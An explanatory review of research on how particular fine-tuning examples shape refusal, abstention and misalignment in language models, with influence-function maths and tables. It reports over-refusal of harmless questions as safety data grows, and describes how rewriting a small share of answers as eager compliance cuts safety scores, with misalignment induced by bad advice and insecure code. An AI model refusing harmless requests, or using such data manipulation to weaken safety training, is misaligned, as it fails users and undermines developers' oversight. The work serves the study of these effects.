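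Real refusals are not perfectly interchangeable, and their differences should also matter most near the threshold. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general exchanges plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. Training always lasted three epochs, or about 470 steps, and adding 1,000 safety examples made it only 5% longer. They either chose the safety examples at random or took only refusals of harmful instructions, spread evenly over different kinds of harm. The table shows how often attacks designed to bypass the model's safety training succeeded.

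| Safety examples added | Random choice | Selected refusals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% | 7.3 points |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% | 7.0 points |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% | 2.5 points |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.9 points |

Without any safety examples, about 58% of attacks succeeded. The choice of examples mattered most at 100 and 150 examples, where the success rate was falling fastest, and hardly at all at 500 or more. Results varied more between random selections at 150 examples (±3.7 points) than at 1,000 (±0.9), although some of this variation may come from training itself. Selected sets did better partly because they contained more safety examples, since the random sets also included helpful answers to harmless instructions.

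### More safety examples, more needless refusals

Adding safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Pham and colleagues found that their models refused more of these questions as the number of safety examples grew, while the gains in safety became smaller. They recommend using a small, carefully chosen set.

In the one-example study, adding more safety examples likewise improved safety only slightly and noticeably worsened performance on the useful task. Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness with tests of database queries, mathematics, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, and these tests may not reveal needless refusals. All three models in the table above ended up complying with fewer harmful requests than they had before any fine-tuning, so they may also have become more cautious with harmless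 ones.

### Can more epochs replace more examples?

If repeating an example works like adding another of the same kind, longer training lowers the number of examples needed. In the made-up case, suppose the effect depends only on how many times training uses a refusal. Then $k$ refusals over $E$ epochs have the same effect as $kE/3$ refusals over three epochs.

| Refusals in the data | Refusal rate, 3 epochs | Effect of removing one | Refusal rate, 10 epochs | Effect of removing one |
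|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | less than 0.1 point | 45% | 42 points |
| 10 | 45% | 21 points | 90% | none |
| 200 | 90% | none | 90% | none |

Longer training makes the model depend far more on each refusal if the data contains three refusals, and far less if it contains ten, because three and ten are on opposite sides of the threshold. However, extra epochs also repeat the examples that work against refusal, so the threshold stays the same if only the share of refusals matters.

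Most of the experiments can't show whether training length matters, because they held it fixed while changing the data. Dubiński et al. and Ouyang et al. trained on their mixtures for one epoch, and Pham et al. for three. Wang et al. and Rao et al. tracked recovery step by step, but the number of good examples grew with the number of steps. Schreiber and Goldstein did vary training length on the same data, and found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task.

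Paulo and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the number of examples from that of the number of training steps. A single pass through 59 examples, 1% of their bad career advice, did not cause substantial misalignment. But with batches of 16, that pass lasted only four steps, and the learning rate was still warming up. They then repeated small sets of examples until the number of steps matched training on the full dataset, which took about 100 passes for 59 examples. With this longer training, the 1% they had estimated to be most influential produced most of the full dataset's misalignment, while the 1% estimated to be least influential produced almost none.

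With enough repetition, the model's behaviour depended on which 59 examples it had trained on, even though all of them were bad career advice. The two sets came from opposite ends of the ranking, so two random sets of 59 would probably differ less in their effect.

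## Which examples carry the behaviour, and does removing them change it?

Paulo and colleagues ranked all 5,900 examples by estimated influence and picked 59 from each end. To avoid retraining the model 5,900 times, they used influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one example had counted slightly more or less in training. Researchers can check the ranking by deleting or altering the top examples and training again. So far, these checks have given conflicting results.

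### The influence-function formula

Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat w$ that minimize $F$, the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example, $z_k$, a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let $\hat w(\varepsilon)$ be the new minimum. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

$$\nabla F(\hat w(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla f(\hat w(\varepsilon); z_k) = 0$$

The two terms must keep cancelling as $\varepsilon$ changes. Differentiating at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

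$$H\,\frac{d\hat w}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla f(\hat w; z_k) = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\hat w}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla f(\hat w; z_k)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how $F$ curves in every direction. Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z_k$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$ and shifts the parameters by about $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla f(\hat w; z_k)$. Multiplying by the slope of the chosen behaviour $m$ gives the estimated influence:

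$$\mathrm{Inf}(z_k) \approx -\frac1n\,\nabla m(\hat w)^{\mathsf T} H^{-1}\,\nabla f(\hat w; z_k)$$

An example therefore gets a high score if its gradient is still large and points in a direction that changes the behaviour. The score is even higher if the average loss is flat in that direction, because the other examples then do little to stop the parameters from moving that way.

Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and ten training examples, each with the loss $\frac12(w-a)^2$. Nine have $a=0$ and one has $a=10$. Training ends at the average, $w=1$. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the example with $a=10$ is $1-10=-9$, so the formula predicts that removing this example would shift $w$ by $-9/10=-0.9$, to 0.1. Retraining on the other nine gives $w=0$, a shift of $-1$.

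Suppose also that the model refuses a certain request with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, which is 73% at $w=1$. The slope there is about 0.197, so the formula predicts that removal would lower the refusal rate by 18 percentage points, but the actual fall is 23 points. Part of this error comes from treating a complete removal as a tiny change in weight, and that part would nearly vanish with 1,000 examples. The rest comes from treating the refusal curve as a straight line.

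### Why the estimate can differ from retraining

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. Developers usually stop fine-tuning before that, and the estimate can then be badly wrong. In the one-parameter example, suppose training starts at $w=0$ and uses all the examples at every step, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | Estimated shift from removing the odd example | Actual shift |
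|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The example's actual effect grows tenfold between the first step and the fiftieth, while the estimated effect falls slightly. An influence score computed at the end of a short run therefore can't show whether longer training makes a model depend more on an example, so testing this requires retraining.

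In a neural network, the loss may also be flat or curve downward in some directions, in which case $H$ has no inverse or gives misleading shifts. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Adding 1 in the example above would halve the estimated shift.

Juhan Bae, Roger Grosse and colleagues showed in 2022 that such remedies change what the formula estimates. With damping, it approximates what would happen if training continued from the finished model with the example's weight slightly changed, while penalizing any departure from that model's parameters and predictions. This differs from estimating how the model would have turned out if it had never trained on the example. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, so a further approximation is necessary. Most of the studies below use EK-FAC, which replaces each layer's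 part of the Hessian with a product of much smaller matrices.

Two evaluations from 2026 tested how well the rankings work in small models trained from scratch. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction. For test items that only the first model got right, they checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contained the construction. With the largest dataset, up to 86% did for constructions like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". Many of the high-scoring sentences that lacked the construction were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, so influence scores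 are not always the best way to find relevant data.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the rankings by deleting highly ranked sentences and retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data) and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. For every phenomenon and all five sets of starting weights, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the rankings were not just identifying generally useful sentences.

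### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

For fine-tuning, the most detailed experiment is in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026). They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for one epoch of 500 steps on the same 64,000 exchanges from a general instruction dataset. They mainly studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Abstention resembles refusal, but the model declines because of a lack of knowledge rather than a risk of harm.

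They estimated each exchange's influence on the probability of abstaining answers to 300 separate questions, then selected the 1,600 exchanges (2.5%) that should most encourage abstention and the 1,600 that should most discourage it. In one of the encouraging exchanges, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant replies that it cannot provide one for a fictional character. In one of the discouraging exchanges, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the assistant compares them anyway.

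In separate runs, they deleted each set, doubled its weight in the loss, or replaced only the assistant's answers. The replacements were either generic abstentions or generic statements of willingness to help, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." They made the same changes to random sets of the same size. Every run used the same data order, and they tested the models repeatedly during training.

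Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, unstable effects that were not reliably larger than the effects of changing random examples, and that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 exchanges instead of 1,600, did not produce a consistent pattern.

Rewriting the selected answers as abstentions had much stronger effects. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, with and without the rewriting.

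| Model | Unchanged | Random set rewritten | Encouraging set rewritten | Discouraging set rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting a selected 2.5% of the data raised abstention by 7 to 21 points, compared with at most 5.5 points for a random 2.5%. The gains were largest on the kinds of question Luo and colleagues used for the ranking. Rewriting the answers as statements of willingness lowered abstention, and rewriting more exchanges generally strengthened both effects. The models also became somewhat too cautious. With the original data, 77% of OLMo2-7B's abstentions were correct, compared with 68% after the discouraging set was rewritten.

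Rewriting can have more effect than deletion because it adds a new answer as well as removing the old one. If the model already fits the old answer well, removing it changes little, but a new answer to which the model assigns low probability has a large gradient. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the influence scores with abstentions as the answers, the scores of the discouraging exchanges changed sign, meaning that those exchanges became encouraging.

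Deleting examples tests whether abstention depended on what the original exchanges taught, while rewriting the answers in 2.5% of the data tests how far someone could change the behaviour that way. Rewriting is closer to uniform stability, which considers the effect of replacing examples.

### Effects that fade and effects that grow

Luo and colleagues compared models with and without a change to the same subset of the training data at several points in training, so they could see how the subset's effect developed. Because most experiments vary either the training length or the data, their comparison is the closest available test of whether longer fine-tuning makes behaviour depend more on a subset.

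The effect of rewriting the encouraging exchanges as abstentions was often large early on, then gradually faded. The effect of rewriting the discouraging ones could appear slowly and was still growing at later tests. The discouraging set had the largest final effect except in Gemma3-4B. When Luo and colleagues instead chose exchanges by how strongly the model's activations indicated that a question was unanswerable, rewriting them as statements of willingness had a stronger effect early on, but the advantage did not last.

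The effect may have grown because the model had trained on more of the rewritten exchanges, even if the effect of each one stayed the same or shrank. Each run lasted one epoch, so halfway through, the model had trained on only about half of them.

More exposure cannot explain the fading. The original versions of the encouraging exchanges may also teach abstention, but more slowly than the short, generic replacements, which would let the unmodified run catch up. If so, the subset affects how soon the model learns to abstain more than whether it does.

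The learning rate fell to zero over each run, which makes the effects of training length harder to isolate. Luo and colleagues did not vary the peak rate for any one model. Gemma3-4B had the lowest peak rate, $9\times10^{-6}$, compared with $3\times10^{-5}$ to $4.5\times10^{-5}$ for the others, but it also comes from a different model family, so its unusual result is weak evidence about the effect of the learning rate. No exchange appeared twice, so the experiment does not show what happens over several epochs, when memorization rises most.

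### The results for refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for refusals of harmful requests, but only with OLMo2-7B and only early in training. The dataset already contains carefully chosen safety examples, so they tested the model while its safety was still improving. The table shows the average score on five tests of harmful requests and attempts to bypass safety training. Higher scores are safer, and the model trained on the original data scored 80.5%.

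| Change to 1,600 exchanges | Encouraging set | Discouraging set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten as refusals | 84.9% | 81.8% | 79.7% |
| Rewritten as willingness to help | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Weight doubled | 78.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Deleted | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.2% |

Deleting the 1,600 exchanges that should matter most for refusal lowered the average score by 1.3 points, less than deleting a random 1,600 did. Rewriting a random 1,600 as statements of willingness lowered it by about 26 points. Rewriting the encouraging exchanges instead lowered it a further 9 points, and rewriting the discouraging ones lowered it no further. Most of the fall therefore came from the content of the new answers, and less of it from which exchanges were rewritten. In the last section's terms, the behaviour depended more on a kind of example than on particular ones.

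Rewriting the encouraging set's answers as refusals also worsened the score on XSTest, a test for needless refusals, from 51.6% to 25.2%. But the score fell to the same figure when the answers were rewritten to express willingness to help, so it cannot measure needless refusal alone.

### Ranking bad advice

Deletion worked better in the experiments on bad career advice. OLMo 3 7B's misalignment rate was about 45% after Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of the examples, about 40% after they removed the most influential 20%, and almost 55% after they removed the least influential 20%. The gaps were similar when they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant.

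The ranking also predicted misalignment for examples between its extremes. The examples were divided into ten groups by estimated influence, and a separate model was trained on each group. Misalignment generally rose with influence, though not at every step. It was 20 points higher after training on the most influential tenth than on a random tenth, and 20 points lower after training on the least influential tenth.

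The most influential answers tended to be confidently and obviously wrong. One tells a would-be interior designer to spend six months doing nothing but watching home renovation shows. A typical low-influence answer gives fairly reasonable advice, suggesting that a future salesperson read books on negotiation and practise sales pitches with friends. But wrongness and overconfidence explained only part of the influence ranking, since selecting examples by those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

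The ranking also depended partly on the model. Influence scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were often lower and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. A model's own scores generally worked best for filtering its data. Luo and colleagues found more agreement for abstention, where a ranking from OLMo2-1B generally still worked much better than random selection for the other three models.

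Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on four datasets, including medical advice and computer code. They estimated how much each example affected the strength of a direction in the model's activations, such as one associated with "evil" text, rather than the probability of particular answers. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the models' scores for evil or sycophantic answers. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model much more "evil" than training on everything; with insecure code, the score rose from about 1% to roughly 10%.

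However, half of each dataset was harmless, so a method can do well on this test just by separating bad examples from good ones, because removing the top-ranked examples then lowers the share of bad data. The main comparison was between removing the most and the least influential examples, which shows that the ranking matters but not how much either result differs from removing examples at random. Paulo and colleagues' experiments used only bad advice, so they are better evidence that some bad examples matter more than others.

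Filtering ordinary fine-tuning data also often changes behaviour less than expected. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried several ways of finding the data responsible for broad habits of an OLMo model, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing that data and retraining had very little effect on most of the habits. A reader who attempted a quick replication of the bold-type result found that removing the bold type did help when applied to the right data, so some failures may come from filtering the wrong examples.

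### Why deletion worked in some studies

The table compares the three studies that deleted influential examples and also tested random deletion.

| Study | Examples deleted | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Effect compared with random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1,600 of 64,000 (2.5%) | 1 | $9\times10^{-6}$ to $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | No consistent difference |
| Paulo and colleagues | 1,180 of 5,900 (20%) | 1 | $10^{-4}$ | Misalignment about 5 points lower |
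| Dai and colleagues | 60,000 of 2.4 million (2.5%) | 14 to 17 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | Accuracy about 12 points lower (median) |

Luo and colleagues found no consistent effect, while Paulo and colleagues found one. Both trained for one epoch, so the number of epochs cannot explain the difference. The learning rate might contribute to it. Paulo and colleagues used a higher rate, but they trained with LoRA, for which developers usually choose higher rates, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

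The share of data deleted is a more convincing explanation. If the 5-point fall from deleting 20% of the bad advice were spread evenly across the deleted examples, deleting 2.5% would lower misalignment by only about 0.6 points. Paulo and colleagues averaged 12 runs for each version of the data, while Luo and colleagues followed individual runs and smoothed the curves, so an effect that small would be indistinguishable from the variation between runs.

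Yet Dai and colleagues found large effects from deleting only 2.5% of the training data. Their models made 14 to 17 passes over the remaining data before the test, so repetition may have made the deletions matter more. But the models started from random weights and had no other source of grammatical knowledge, whereas a fine-tuned model may have already learned during pre-training how to abstain. The experiments cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having no prior knowledge.

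The type of data probably also matters. All the career advice was meant to be bad, so deleting the strongest examples left weaker ones of the same kind. In a general instruction dataset, a few thousand exchanges may teach the model to admit ignorance, and those left after a deletion may be enough to maintain the behaviour.

### Redundancy and interaction

Influence functions handle such redundancy badly, because they estimate a group's influence by adding up the influences of its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how the examples work together. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla f(\hat w; z_i)$ be the direction in which removing example $i$ shifts the parameters, and let $u_G$ be the sum of these over a group $G$. Removing the group changes a measurement $m$ by about

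$$\frac1n\,\nabla m^{\mathsf T} u_G + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_G^{\mathsf T} H_m\,u_G$$

where $H_m$ describes how $m$ curves. The first term is the usual sum. The second splits into one contribution for every pair of examples, $\kappa(i,j) = u_i^{\mathsf T} H_m u_j$, which is positive if the two examples change the measurement in similar ways.

Suppose $m$ is the model's loss on refusals of harmful requests, and the training data contains 100 nearly identical refusals. The model has already learned to refuse, so the loss is close to its minimum and its slope is small. Say that removing $k$ of the refusals raises the loss by

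$$0.001k + 0.0001k^2$$

Removing one refusal raises the loss by 0.0011, which no test would detect. Adding up 100 such effects gives 0.11, but removing all 100 refusals together raises the loss by 1.1, which cuts the probability of a typical refusal to a third of its previous value. The formula is reliable only for small shifts in the parameters, so the result for removing all 100 is just an illustration. Still, it shows how a group of refusals can matter even when each one looks dispensable.

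Examples can also be complementary. For a classifier that predicts one of two labels with logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that

$$\kappa(a,b) = (p_a-y_a)(p_b-y_b)\,\langle x_a,x_b\rangle_M$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is the correct label (0 or 1) and the last factor measures how similar the inputs are. Two similar inputs with the same label give a positive value, which means that adding both helps less than their separate effects suggest. With different labels the value is negative, and the pair helps more than the sum. A refusal to help poison a neighbour and a helpful answer about poisoning weeds might form such a pair, since together they teach the model where to draw the line.

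Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining on six combinations of small models and datasets. They chose groups of similar examples, which are the hardest for ordinary influence functions. Their method ranked the groups' effects more accurately in all six cases, improving the rank correlation by up to 0.67.

They also used it to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on the examples with the highest individual influence averaged 57.3 on seven tests of reasoning and reading, compared with 63.0 for random examples. On school mathematics, they scored 19.4%, compared with 46.8% for random examples. Penalising overlap with examples already chosen raised the average to 66.9. The individually most influential examples can therefore make a poor group, although none of these tests measured safety.

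A behaviour may even survive the removal of every example that directly teaches it. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia, a model trained on the full data recalled about 660 of the facts that had enough support in the data. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of such a fact, for example Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that half appeared at least 30,000 times in the data. A new model trained on the remaining text lost only 261 of the facts that the first model had recalled. It may have produced the others from common answers or related facts, or learned them from sentences that the filter missed.

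The behaviour could therefore depend strongly on a larger group of examples, even though deletion had weak effects in Luo and colleagues' experiment. To test this, a researcher would have to delete a growing share of all the exchanges that teach abstention, including low-ranked ones, until the behaviour changed. Repeating the test after one, three and ten epochs would show whether longer training makes the behaviour more or less dependent on the group.
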